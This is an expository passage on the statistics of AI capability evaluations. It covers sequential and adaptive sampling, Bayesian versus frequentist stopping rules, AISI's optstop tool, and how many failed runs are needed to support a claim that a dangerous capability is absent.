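If almost every model answers a question correctly, another correct answer adds little to an estimate of a new model's score. An evaluator can therefore choose informative questions more often and weight the results to correct for the uneven selection. In a benchmark of 100 questions, uniform sampling gives each question a 1% chance of selection. If one question has a 4% chance instead, its result gets a quarter of the weight. The evaluator has to set these chances before seeing the result, and every question that could still affect the score needs some chance of selection.

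*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) uses the records of earlier models to predict which questions will be informative. The method matched the precision of uniform sampling with up to five times fewer questions. However, its intervals assume a fixed budget of questions, and their coverage is approximately correct in large samples. An evaluator who stops as soon as the interval looks narrow enough loses that coverage guarantee.

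Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, look for a method that allows early stopping. They use a table of which questions earlier models answered correctly to predict a new model's chance of success on each question in a fixed set, and they update these predictions after every answer. They then compare two ways of testing each candidate score.

One method, reverse information projection, takes a candidate score of, say, 60% and finds the set of question-by-question probabilities that average 60% and are closest to the predictions. The bet is the likelihood ratio between the predictions and that set. If the predictions are exactly right, no other valid method accumulates evidence faster on average, but wrong predictions directly slow it down.

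The other method corrects the average prediction using the weighted difference between the latest result and its prediction. It then bets on whether this corrected estimate is above or below the candidate score. Bad predictions make the estimate noisier but leave it correct on average, so this method is less sensitive to them.

Hsu and Shekhar combined both methods with four rules for choosing the next question. One picks questions expected to produce the most evidence against the two ends of the current interval. Another picks uniformly at random. The other two combine these approaches with picking questions that improve the predictions, one on a fixed schedule and the other in response to the data. In tests on 500 questions with simulated models, no rule was always best, and uniform sampling sometimes beat the more elaborate rules. With the corrected estimate, uniform sampling was competitive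 for every type of model tested.

Uneven selection forces the bettor to make smaller bets, which helps to explain this. A question with a small chance of selection gets a large weight, so one surprising answer can move the estimate a long way. The bettor must keep every bet small enough that such an answer would not bankrupt them. By Hsu and Shekhar's formula, if the least likely question has a tenth of the chance it would have under uniform sampling, the largest safe bet against a candidate score of 10% is about a ninth of its size under uniform sampling.

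The evidence is preliminary because the simulations with predicted probabilities used only 16 repetitions per setting. The software also tested a grid of candidate scores, which Hsu and Shekhar say does not in general preserve the coverage guarantee. Still, uniform sampling is a sensible default when an evaluator has no good records of similar models, as is likely for a new kind of capability.

### CELEUS and the cost of grading

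*CELEUS* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows larger gains from choosing questions adaptively. The method first guesses the result of every question in the pool, with help from a smaller surrogate model. In each round it chooses a question, favoring those where the guess is most likely to be wrong, and obtains the true result. It then estimates the score for the whole pool from the known results, the guesses for the rest, and a weighted correction for the latest guess. This estimate is right on average however poor the guesses are, so the usual betting games turn it into a confidence sequence.

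Zhou and colleagues ran the method until the interval was 5 percentage points wide. The table gives the median number of questions needed on three benchmarks. The baseline is a standard betting method with uniform sampling, and the middle column shows a version of CELEUS with uniform sampling and no surrogate.

| Benchmark | Pool size | Baseline | Without surrogate | Full CELEUS | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
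| SST-2 (sentiment) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 | 54% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 | 60% |
| AG News (news topics) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 | 62% |

Most of the saving appears in the middle column, which includes neither the surrogate nor the adaptive choice of questions. Adding both saves a further 18% to 37%.

These counts include only the questions that need grading. CELEUS chooses them using the tested model's answers to the entire pool, so it reduces the number of reference answers or human judgments needed, but not the number of runs. This is valuable when experts have to mark long answers, but it would help little with a cyber range, where a run can take 15 hours and checking whether it succeeded is comparatively easy.

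*CELEUS* also shows a problem with an earlier adaptive method, Cer-Eval, which sorts questions into groups using the results so far and then computes its interval from the same results. Cer-Eval's guarantee assumes the groups were fixed in advance. In a simulation with a stated error rate of 5%, its final interval missed the true value 16.1% of the time, compared with 2.1% for CELEUS.

### One pooled sequence or one for each type of task

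Evaluators often divide tasks into types, or strata, such as finding software flaws, writing exploits and moving through a network. They can either draw tasks from the whole mix and keep one pooled confidence sequence, or keep a separate sequence for each type and combine them.

Hait compared the pooled design with designs that use 57 separate sequences, using published results for 15 language models on MMLU's 57 subjects. The test was whether the best model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, really outperformed the runner-up, which trailed it by about 10 percentage points. With each subject weighted equally, the pooled design needed a median of 305 comparisons to answer this, while the best of the designs with separate sequences needed 30,385. Under two other weightings of the subjects, the pooled design again needed 305, compared with 23,985 and 27,585 for separate sequences.

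A rough calculation explains most of this hundredfold gap. Each separate sequence gets only 1/57 of the data, so the evaluator needs 57 times as many comparisons to make it as narrow as the pooled one. Each also gets only 1/57 of alpha, which roughly doubles the number needed.

In return for the extra comparisons, the separate sequences give a valid interval for every subject and let evaluators change the weights afterwards. Hait also calls them a deliberately conservative baseline, because other stratified methods combine the evidence across subjects more efficiently when only the overall result matters. Evaluators who can list a few possible weightings in advance can compromise and use fewer comparisons. Intervals for all three of Hait's weightings at once took a median of 445 comparisons, in a version that checked the results more often.

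For dangerous capabilities, the pooled average may be the wrong quantity to estimate. If a model succeeds 60% of the time on one of ten equally weighted task types and never on the others, its average is 6%. A pooled evaluation would correctly put that average below the 10% threshold but would not reveal the 60% success rate on the one task type.

To report a separate interval for each of the ten types with a joint error rate of 5%, the evaluator has to give each one an alpha of 0.5%. With the sequence that starts at 10%, a type with no successes then needs 72 runs instead of 46. But an evaluator who wants to claim only that all ten rates are below 10% can keep alpha at 5% for each type. If that claim is false, at least one type has a rate of 10% or more. The evaluator can then make the claim only if that type's sequence wrongly puts its rate below 10%, which has at most a 5% chance. In the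 best case, where every run fails, the claim takes 46 runs per type, or 460 in total.

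## Bayesian stopping rules and whether the stopping rule matters

Confidence sequences, betting tests and planned interim looks all require stronger evidence from evaluators who check the results early. Many Bayesian statisticians think this is a mistake. In their view, the reason for stopping does not affect what the completed runs show about the model. Optstop, a tool AISI released in August 2026 to shorten evaluations, relies on this view.

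### The argument for ignoring the stopping rule

Suppose two evaluators each get 2 successes in 50 runs and want to claim, at an alpha of 5%, that the success rate is below 10%. The first planned 50 runs. The second planned to stop at the second success, which came on run 50. A model with a success rate of exactly 10% would have 2 or fewer successes in 50 runs 11.2% of the time, so the first evaluator's result is inconclusive. The same model would need 50 or more runs to reach its second success only 3.7% of the time, so the second evaluator can make the claim.

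The statistician George Barnard objected to this kind of difference in the late 1940s because he didn't want an experimenter's intentions to affect the conclusions. *The likelihood principle* (Berger and Wolpert, 1988) sets out the full argument, using a proof Allan Birnbaum published in 1962. The proof has two premises. The first, conditionality, is that if a coin flip decides which of two experiments to carry out, only the one carried out provides evidence. The second, sufficiency, is that two results of the same experiment provide the same evidence if the difference between them is pure chance, unrelated to the unknown quantity.

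Suppose a coin flip decides which of the two plans an evaluator follows, and let p be the success rate. The first plan produces 2 successes in 50 runs with probability 1,225 × p² × (1 − p)^48, because two successes can be placed among 50 runs in 1,225 ways. The second plan ends on run 50 with probability 49 × p² × (1 − p)^48, because the last run must succeed and the other success can be any of the first 49. The first probability is 25 times the second, whatever p is. Someone who knows only that one of these two results occurred should therefore give the first plan a probability of 25/26, and learning which plan was used gives no further information about p. By sufficiency, the two results are the same evidence. By conditionality, the coin flip doesn't affect that evidence, so the two evaluators should draw the same conclusion even if nobody flipped a coin.

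The likelihood of a success rate p is the probability of the observed results if p is the true rate. The likelihood principle states that two results are the same evidence about p if their likelihoods, as functions of p, differ only by a constant factor. A stopping rule that depends only on the observed results adds no factor that depends on p, so it doesn't change the evidence. This is called the stopping rule principle. Bayesian methods satisfy both principles automatically. They multiply a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of p, by the likelihood, then rescale the product to add up to 1. The result is the posterior, the distribution after seeing the results. The rescaling removes any constant factor in the likelihood, so the factor doesn't affect the posterior.

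Anyone who rejects the likelihood principle has to reject at least one of the premises it follows from, and Berger and Wolpert think one of those premises, conditionality, is the most obvious idea in statistics. Even so, Barnard later supported only a limited version of the likelihood principle, and Birnbaum came close to rejecting it.

Berger and Wolpert also try to show that letting the stopping rule matter leads to absurd results. A scientist brings a statistician 100 measurements with a z-score of 2.0, just significant at the 5% level, but admits to having planned another 100 if the first batch wasn't significant. Testing twice raises the required z-score to 2.18, so the result is no longer significant. The scientist collects the second batch and gets 2.2, but would collect a third if a grant is renewed, so the statistician can't interpret the data until the grant decision arrives.

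The principle doesn't hold when the stopping rule is informative, meaning that it carries information about the success rate that the results don't contain. For example, suppose a developer cuts off an outside team's access because the developer's own unpublished tests have started to succeed. The timing of the cutoff is then evidence about the success rate beyond what the team's runs provide, so the team shouldn't ignore the reason for stopping. Berger and Wolpert consider such rules rare in practice.

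### The frequentist objection

Frequentists judge a method by how often it misleads the people who use it. *Error statistics doesn't blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025) argues that researchers need the error rate of the whole procedure both to limit mistakes and, once the data are in, to judge what conclusions the result warrants. On this view, the two evaluators have different evidence because their procedures would mislead them at different rates.

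The standard example uses a 95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, which contains 95% of the posterior probability. With a flat prior and plenty of runs, it is almost identical to an ordinary 95% confidence interval, so it is just as open to sampling to a foregone conclusion. *Blogging the likelihood principle* (2012) describes an experimenter who samples until the average is 1.96 standard errors from zero and reaches that point at observation 169. Under the stopping rule principle, this result provides the same evidence as the same average from a planned sample of 169. Berger and Wolpert concede that if the true value is zero, intervals obtained this way never contain it.

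Bayesians reply that a flat prior gives no special weight to any single value, so an analyst who suspects that the rate is exactly 10% should give that value extra weight in the prior. Doing so changes the answer a great deal. Suppose an evaluator gives a 50% probability to a rate of exactly 10% and spreads the other 50% evenly from 0 to 100%. If the observed rate after 10,000 runs is three standard errors above 10%, an ordinary test gives a p-value of about 0.1%. But the posterior probability of exactly 10% rises to about 60%, because most of the alternative rates fit the data far worse than 10% does. This reply is less useful in practice because the models that cause trouble have rates near 10%, but hardly ever exactly 10%.

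A stronger reply is that Bayesians can't expect to mislead themselves by choosing when to stop, because before the first run the expected posterior probability equals the prior under any stopping rule. If an evaluator gives a model a 20% chance of being above the threshold, they should expect at most a 20/95 chance, or about 21%, that the posterior ever reaches 95%. *When several Bayesians agree that there will be no reasoning to a foregone conclusion* (1996) gives general conditions under which an investigator can't design an experiment that is certain to lower the probability of a hypothesis. It also considers an onlooker whose prior differs from the investigator's, as the prior of someone reading an evaluation report usually does.

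Berger and Wolpert doubt that such arguments will satisfy a frequentist. They quote the statistician Leonard Savage, who heard of the stopping rule principle from Barnard in 1952 and was scandalized that a professional could propose something so plainly wrong. Ten years later, he could scarcely believe that anyone resisted it.

### What a posterior guarantees

Frequentist and Bayesian methods give different guarantees. A frequentist method limits the error rate whatever the true success rate is. A Bayesian posterior is calibrated if the true success rates are distributed as the prior assumes, meaning that claims given a 95% probability are true 95% of the time.

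Rouder (2014), in *Optional stopping*, used simulations to show that posterior odds are calibrated. The true effect was zero in half of the experiments and 0.4 standard deviations in the other half. Among experiments with a fixed sample of 10 observations and posterior odds of about 3.5 to 1 in favor of no effect, the effect was zero in 3,072 and nonzero in 858, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. The odds remained accurate when sampling stopped as soon as they reached 10 to 1 in either direction, and even when it stopped at the first p-value below 5%, although this second rule gave the ordinary test a false positive rate of 11.5%.

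The reason is the same as in the proof of Wald's limits. If each sequence of results is c times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, so is the whole collection of sequences.

Calibration does little to limit the chance of a false claim about a particular model, however. Suppose an evaluator considers all success rates from 0 to 100% equally likely, checks the posterior after every run, and claims that the rate is above 10% once the probability of this reaches 95%. One success in the first two runs is enough. If the true rates were spread evenly over that range, fewer than 2% of the claims made within 50 runs would be false. But the evaluator would falsely make the claim within 50 runs 37% of the time for a model at exactly 10%, and 13% of the time for a model at 5%.

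These figures are consistent because, under the prior, 90% of models are above the threshold, so true claims far outnumber false ones. The prior odds are 9 to 1, and the runs only have to raise them to 19 to 1. An evaluator whose models are mostly just below 10% would make false claims far more often than the posterior implies.

de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, found the same weakness in a standard Bayesian test of whether a fertilizer changes the height of wheat. When they drew the true effects from the test's default prior, the posterior odds were accurate with or without optional stopping. They then fixed the true height at 130 cm, against 100 cm for the old fertilizer. The odds were still roughly right for a fixed sample, but with early stopping they overstated the evidence considerably.

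They argue that few researchers believe their default priors. Under the default prior in this test, for example, a fertilizer would have more than a 5% chance of adding six meters to two-meter corn. An evaluator who assumes that every success rate is equally likely is probably also choosing a prior for convenience, since nobody expects dangerous capabilities to be distributed that way.

### When a Bayes factor is also an e-value

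A Bayes factor is the probability of the results under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds. If a hypothesis covers many success rates, the probability of the results is averaged over those rates, weighted by a prior.

Suppose the null hypothesis is a rate of exactly 10%, and the alternative spreads its probability evenly from 10% to 100%. Under the alternative, the first run succeeds with probability 55%. A success therefore gives a Bayes factor of 0.55/0.10 = 5.5, and a failure gives 0.45/0.90 = 0.5. For a model whose true rate is 10%, the Bayes factor averages 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so it is an e-value. This remains true as runs accumulate, whatever prior the alternative uses. The usual limit of 20 therefore keeps the error rate at or below 5%, as Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018) prove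 in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*.

The guarantee weakens if the null hypothesis also covers a range. Suppose the null's prior is uniform over success rates from 0 to 10%, which gives the first run a 5% chance of success. A success now gives a Bayes factor of 11 and a failure gives 0.47. The average Bayes factor is still 1 for models drawn from the null's prior, but it is 1.53 for a model with a success rate of exactly 10%. An evaluator who makes a claim once the Bayes factor reaches 20 would have a 7.4% chance of making a false claim about that model within 50 runs.

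The remedy here is to put all of the null's probability on 10%, the rate hardest to distinguish from the alternative. The Bayes factor then averages at most 1 for every rate up to 10%. Hendriksen and colleagues describe a general method for finding a suitable prior for the null once the analyst has chosen one for the alternative. They also prove that some familiar tests don't need this adjustment. In the Bayesian t-test, for example, the bound on the error rate holds for every possible value of the unknown standard deviation, as long as the stopping rule doesn't depend on the units of measurement.

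The stopping rule principle fails when the prior depends on the stopping rule. Jeffreys' prior, a popular default for success rates, takes one form for a fixed number of runs and another for sampling until a fixed number of successes. With 2 successes in 50 runs, the first form gives a posterior mean success rate of 4.9% and the second gives 4.0%. An evaluator who hasn't decided when to stop doesn't know which form to use. De Heide and Grünwald also warn about priors that depend on the data.

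Hendriksen and colleagues suggest that calibration may be enough for exploratory work. When a decision affects money or health, they expect most researchers to want error rates that hold at every true value, because few would trust their priors enough to rely on calibration alone. A decision to release a model seems closer to the second case.

### How optstop decides when to stop

Pilditch cites the stopping rule principle as a key justification for optstop, a tool that works with Inspect, AISI's evaluation software. It is for benchmarks with many items, each of which the model attempts several times. It can stop further attempts at a single item or end the whole benchmark.

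The main rule is precision. By default, optstop calculates a 97% credible interval for the model's average performance and stops when the interval is less than 5 percentage points wide. The second rule, stabilization, is a fallback for intervals that shrink too slowly. It fits a straight line to the most recent interval widths and stops if the line is almost flat and isn't getting steeper. If neither rule stops the evaluation, it runs to its planned end.

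For items scored as success or failure, a hierarchical model combines the results:

log-odds of success on item i = μ + σzᵢ

Here μ is the level for a typical item, σ is how much items differ, and zᵢ is item i's position relative to the others. The model estimates these parameters together, which pulls the estimate for an item with few runs toward the rest of the group. This prevents one lucky success from making an item look easy, and it works when items have unequal numbers of runs.

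The default prior for μ centers on a 50% success rate and gives a typical item about a 93% chance of a rate above 10%. Evaluators can change it, and those who test for rare capabilities probably should. To decide when to stop running a single item, optstop uses a simpler calculation whose prior depends on that item's results. Pilditch acknowledges that the stopping rule principle doesn't strictly cover this calculation, but argues that the prior's influence fades as runs accumulate.

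A model that rarely succeeds can produce a long string of failures and a narrow interval close to zero, so optstop has a safeguard for low success rates. When the estimated rate is below 1%, the tool multiplies the interval's width by 5 before comparing it with the target, so the actual interval has to be narrower than 1 percentage point. The stabilization rule also becomes five times stricter.

### The nine-setting test

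Pilditch tested optstop with three kinds of scores at low, medium and high performance. Each of the nine combinations had about 200 items and 10 runs per item. The evaluations ran to the end while optstop recorded where it would have stopped, so Pilditch could compare the score at that point with the full score from the same data.

| Type of score | Runs saved | Average saving | Average change in score (0 to 1 scale) |
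|---|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | 59–84% | 73% | 0.006 |
| Rubric, 0 to 10 | 57–92% | 75% | 0.001 |
| Continuous | 93–97% | 95% | 0.011 |

Across all nine settings, optstop saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs, and the score changed by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most. Pilditch notes that the savings depend on the original plan. An evaluator limited to 50 runs has far less to cut than one who planned 2,000.

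The setting closest to the running example was GPT-3.5 Turbo on hard mathematics problems, which it solved about 5% of the time. Optstop would have stopped after 318 of 2,000 runs. Even a 5% success rate was too high to activate the safeguard, so none of the nine settings tested it.

The stabilization rule didn't come into play either. Pilditch tested it separately on simulated data, with a slope limit 100 times looser than the default. The rule stopped all nine evaluations and saved 75% to 81% of the runs, but its behavior at the default setting remains unknown.

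### How often the intervals contain the truth

In a separate simulation with known success rates, Pilditch checked the hierarchical model's coverage for fixed samples of 20, 50 or 100 items. The model's 94% intervals contained the true average only about 80% of the time.

The gap appears to arise because optstop calculates an interval for the average of the items it tested, while the simulation checked whether that interval contained the average of the larger population the items were drawn from. The simulation's results depended on which items were drawn and which runs succeeded, and with its settings, both contributed equally to the uncertainty. The interval from optstop reflects only the second source, so an interval for the population would have to be √2 (about 1.4) times as wide. Without that extra width, a 94% interval has a coverage of about 82%, close to the reported figure. Pilditch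 attributes the gap partly to the limited sample size, but drawing more items would not close it, because both sources of uncertainty would shrink together.

The same tool may therefore give reasonable intervals for a benchmark score but overconfident ones for performance on the wider population of tasks that thresholds usually cover.

Pilditch also reports 100% coverage from a different measurement, which replayed the data from the nine settings in 15 random orders each. In the six settings with success-or-failure or continuous scores, all 90 early intervals contained the score from the full run. That score has sampling error of its own and includes the data behind the early interval, so Pilditch describes the result as a check on precision, not as evidence of calibration. Neither test measured how often an interval contains the true success rate after an early stop.

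### The safeguard for rare successes

Pilditch tested the safeguard on simulated models with intended success rates of 1%, 5%, 10% and 15%. In the data for the 1% model, 0.65% of the 2,000 planned runs succeeded. Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 runs and estimated the success rate at 2.7%, about four times the rate in the full data. With the default multiplier of 5, it stopped after 910 runs and estimated 0.8%. Multipliers of 10 and 50 increased the number of runs to between 1,590 and 1,920 but improved the estimate very little.

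In this test the safeguard switched on whenever the estimated rate was below 10%, but the default limit in the released version is 1%. At run 120 the estimate was 2.7%, so with the default limit the safeguard would have been off, and optstop would have stopped just as it did without the safeguard. The hierarchical model makes this more likely, because its prior centers on 50% and pulls early estimates upward. The safeguard can fail for the models it is meant to cover, before enough data arrive to bring the estimate below 1%.

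The mistake would not have mattered for the 10% threshold, since 0.65% and 2.7% are both below it, but it could matter for a threshold of 1% or 2%. An evaluator could restore the 10% limit used in the test, but this would take many more runs. By the usual formula, an interval 1 percentage point wide takes about 9,000 runs for a model at 5%, compared with about 360 for the ordinary 5-point target.

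### Precise estimates and claims about a threshold

An evaluation can produce a precise estimate before it has strong evidence about a threshold, or the reverse. For a model with a 10% success rate, a 97% interval 5 points wide takes about 680 runs. It would extend from about 7.5% to 12.5%, so the estimate would be precise but the result inconclusive. By contrast, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs settle the positive claim but leave a wide interval, from 72% to almost 100% with a flat prior. A precision rule would require many more runs, even though the decision doesn't need a more precise estimate.

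Stopping once the interval is narrow enough is much less risky than stopping when the results favor a claim, because the rule doesn't depend on the claim's threshold. But it still depends on the results, because the interval for success-or-failure scores shrinks faster when the observed rate is close to zero. If a model with a true success rate of 10% happens to have an observed rate of 7%, the evaluation stops after about 490 runs. If the observed rate is 13%, the evaluation continues to about 850 runs, which leaves more time for the rate to move back toward 10%. Unlucky streaks are therefore somewhat more likely than lucky ones to affect the reported rate, which favors negative claims.

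An evaluator can still use optstop to decide when to stop, then support the claim with a confidence sequence calculated from the same runs. Suppose 16 of 318 runs succeed, about the same rate as in the mathematics setting. A confidence sequence that starts with an estimate of 50% would still include 10%, but one that starts with an estimate of 10% would exclude it and support the negative claim. The guarantee applies only if the evaluator keeps every item in the random draw, because if optstop drops some items based on their results, the rest may have a different average success rate.

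## What a string of failures can show

A developer who wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability usually has a series of runs in which the model failed every time or nearly every time. These failures support the claim only for the fixed configuration used in the runs, because no number of failures with one prompt and set of tools rules out success with another. This is one reason why *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists the inability to establish upper bounds on capabilities among the basic limits of evaluations.

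### The rule of three

If a model's success rate is p, it fails n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim at an alpha of 5% that the rate is below p, the evaluator needs this probability to be at most 5%, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For a threshold of 10%, the right-hand side is 28.4, so the evaluator needs 29 straight failures, compared with 299 for a threshold of 1%. No method with a guaranteed 5% error rate can reach the same conclusion at 10% with fewer than 29, because a model that succeeds exactly 10% of the time has a 5.2% chance of failing 28 times in a row.

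After n straight failures, the same formula gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n) on the success rate. Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Straight failures | Exact 95% upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 29 | 9.8% | 10.3% |
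| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The approximation is slightly too cautious for short series and very good for long ones.

Doctors have known about this problem for decades. Hanley and Lippman-Hand asked in a 1983 paper whether everything is all right if nothing goes wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* later recommended their paper to surgeons who were claiming zero mortality for their operations. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warns that the usual approximate formulas for confidence intervals don't work when nobody has observed an event. These formulas estimate uncertainty from the observed rate, so a rate of zero gives an interval of zero width, as if five failures proved that success was impossible.

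Zhu and Chang (2026) report a zero count correctly in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*. Their fault detector raised no lasting false alarm on any of 20 healthy components, which they report as an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. This is below the 20% they had decided beforehand to tolerate. With a threshold of 10%, the same data would have been inconclusive.

Evaluators rarely run a model on a cyber range as many as 20 times. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model could not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range. The next month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. If AISI also gave the April version ten attempts, as it did on its corporate range, ten failures would be consistent with any success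 rate up to 26%. The two results together would not show that the newer version was better, either. If two equally good versions make ten attempts each and succeed three times in total, the second version gets all three successes about 11% of the time.

AISI was also cautious about the April result because the model got stuck in the range's ordinary office network, so its failures don't necessarily show that it is bad at attacking industrial equipment. A string of failures puts an upper bound on the plausible success rate for the whole task, but it gives little evidence about steps the model never reached.

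An upper limit is also a poor estimate. A model that fails all 10 attempts has a limit of 26% and one that fails all 100 has a limit of 3%, but the difference comes entirely from the number of attempts. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious limits can backfire when used in later predictions or decisions, and recommend a Bayesian prior that uses all the available information. Priors meant to contain no information are not a safe substitute, because they can give different estimates. After 10 failures, a flat prior gives an average success rate of 8.3%, and the fixed-sample form of Jeffreys' prior gives 4.5%.

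### Allowing for a success or two

An evaluator who plans 29 runs can make the negative claim only if all of them fail. Few models below the threshold have a success rate of exactly zero, so many will succeed at least once by chance, and the evaluator won't be able to make the claim. A longer test can support the claim even with one or two successes.

| Planned runs | Successes allowed | Chance of negative claim, true rate 1% | True rate 2% | True rate 5% |
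|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 75% | 56% | 23% |
| 46 | 1 | 92% | 77% | 32% |
| 61 | 2 | 98% | 88% | 41% |

If a model's true success rate is 1%, 46 runs are probably enough. At 5%, an evaluator would need roughly 200 runs for an 80% chance of supporting the claim. The evaluator has to choose one row of the table in advance. Starting with 29 runs and moving down the table after each success is optional stopping, which raises the error rate.

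### What one success costs in a sequential test

Sequential tests let the evaluator continue after a success, but how much that success sets them back depends on the alternative they chose. Suppose the evaluator compares an alternative rate of 2% with the threshold of 10% and updates the likelihood ratio after each run, as in Wald's test. A failure multiplies the ratio by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, so the ratio reaches 20 after 36 straight failures. A success multiplies it by 0.02/0.10 = 0.2, and offsetting that takes about 19 more failures.

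The evaluator could instead compare 10% with a rate of exactly zero, which amounts to the most extreme bet on failure described earlier. Only 29 straight failures are then enough evidence, but after a single success, no number of further failures can be enough.

The next table gives the total number of runs needed for the negative claim with each alternative.

| Rate compared with 10% | No successes | One success | Two successes |
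|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29 | never | never |
| 1% | 32 | 57 | 82 |
| 2% | 36 | 56 | 75 |
| 5% | 56 | 70 | 84 |

An alternative of 2% requires seven more runs than an alternative of zero, but it can still support the claim after a stray success. For a model that never succeeds, the extra runs are wasted. For a model with a true rate of 2%, the comparison with zero supports the claim in 56% of evaluations and can never support it in the rest. The comparison with 2% supports it in only 48% of evaluations by run 36, but in 72% by run 56 and 84% by run 75. An alternative of 1% is a reasonable compromise for a model that the evaluator expects to fail almost always, since it needs only three more runs than an alternative of zero.

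None of these three works well for a model that succeeds 5% of the time. The ratio for 1% tends to shrink and the ratio for 2% hardly grows, so the evaluator would do better to compare 10% with 5% and expect about 180 runs.

Testing against zero is the planned test of 29 runs, except that the evaluator stops at the first success, so being able to look early requires no extra runs. The evaluator must not restart the count after a success. A model at exactly 10% has a 4.7% chance of failing its first 29 runs. If the evaluator restarts the count after every success and continues for up to 58 runs, the chance of seeing 29 failures in a row rises to 18%.

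### Underpowered negative results

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi argue that evaluators readily show what a model can do but rarely provide rigorous evidence of what it can't. They treat the claim that a capability is absent as a one-sided test against a safety threshold, as in the running example.

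They applied this test to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied. An underpowered evaluation has too few runs for a good chance of supporting a claim, even if the claim is true. With a 10% threshold, an evaluation of fewer than 29 runs has no chance of supporting a negative finding, even if every run fails. In April 2026, AISI averaged five runs for its hacking challenges. That is reasonable for an average score over many tasks, but five failures on a single task can't rule out a success rate as high as 45%.

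Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also report that Wald's sequential test gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer runs on average when the capability is absent. The running example gives a similar figure. A fixed test that distinguishes a 2% success rate from a 10% one, with both error rates at 5%, needs 89 runs and allows up to four successes. By Wald's formula, the sequential test averages about 53 runs for a model at 2%, which is 40% fewer. For a model that never succeeds, it ends after 36 runs. But these reductions are relative to a fixed test that allows some successes. An evaluator who is confident that the model will never succeed can plan 29 runs and finish sooner than with the sequential test.

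Developers usually test for several dangerous capabilities at once, and each negative claim adds another chance of a mistake. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose two corrections. One of them, the Bonferroni correction, divides alpha by the number of capabilities. With five capabilities, each claim has an alpha of 1% and needs 44 straight failures instead of 29. With ten, each needs 51. The required number of failures grows slowly because each further failure reduces the p-value by a tenth.

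The Simes correction is less strict. It sorts the p-values of m capabilities from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with kα/m, so the largest only has to be at most α. It is valid for independent tests and for many kinds of positive dependence. On its own, it can reject only the hypothesis that every capability is at or above its threshold, so a developer would learn that at least one capability is below its threshold but not which one. Hochberg's procedure, which builds on Simes' result, supports a separate claim about each capability. If a model fails 29 times in a row on each of ten capabilities, the procedure supports all ten claims with no extra runs. Corrections therefore require the most extra runs when a model passes on some capabilities and fails on others.

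### How far a clean result should shift belief

A decision maker can't learn from a rejected null hypothesis how much less likely the dangerous rate has become. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. Kaur's harm rate is the share of prompts that produce harmful output, and a clean result has no harmful outputs. The calculation requires only independent trials with two outcomes, so it also applies to capability runs that all fail.

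Kaur compares an elevated rate p with an acceptable rate half as large. A clean result in n trials multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

The table shows how many clean trials various conclusions require. The 10% column applies Kaur's formulas to the running example, and the other columns give Kaur's own figures.

| Effect of a clean result | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
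|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of rate p | 13 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Excludes rate p at the 5% level | 29 | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cuts the odds tenfold | 43 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cuts the odds a hundredfold | 86 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Twenty-nine straight failures exclude a 10% success rate at the 5% level, but they reduce the odds of 10% against 5% only about fivefold, because a model with a 5% rate would also often succeed at least once in 29 attempts. The reduction the evaluator needs depends on the stakes. Kaur's rule is to deploy a model once the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1/L, where L is the loss from deploying an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. If L is 100 and the evaluator starts with even odds, the odds must fall a hundredfold, which takes 86 straight failures in the running example.

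For rare harms, the number of trials needed soon becomes impractical. If evaluators can run at most 100,000 trials, a clean result can't halve the odds for rates below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur concludes that evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks for these harms and rely on other kinds of evidence. This boundary is less objective than the formula suggests, since it depends on the maximum number of trials, the required reduction in the odds and the choice to compare p with half of p. Comparing p with zero would halve the number of trials needed.

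The biggest difference between harm tests and capability evaluations is how many runs are practical. Seven of the eight test suites Kaur examined have at least the 299 prompts needed to exclude a harm rate of 1%, although even the largest, with 2,100, is too small to exclude 0.1%. An agent evaluation limited to 50 runs can halve the odds only for rates above 2.7%, and cut them tenfold only for rates above 8.6%. At the median cost and length of GPT-6 Astra's runs on AISI's hardest range, 299 runs would cost about $128,000 and take almost a year and a half if done one after another. A 10% threshold is feasible for such tasks, but a 1% threshold mostly isn't.

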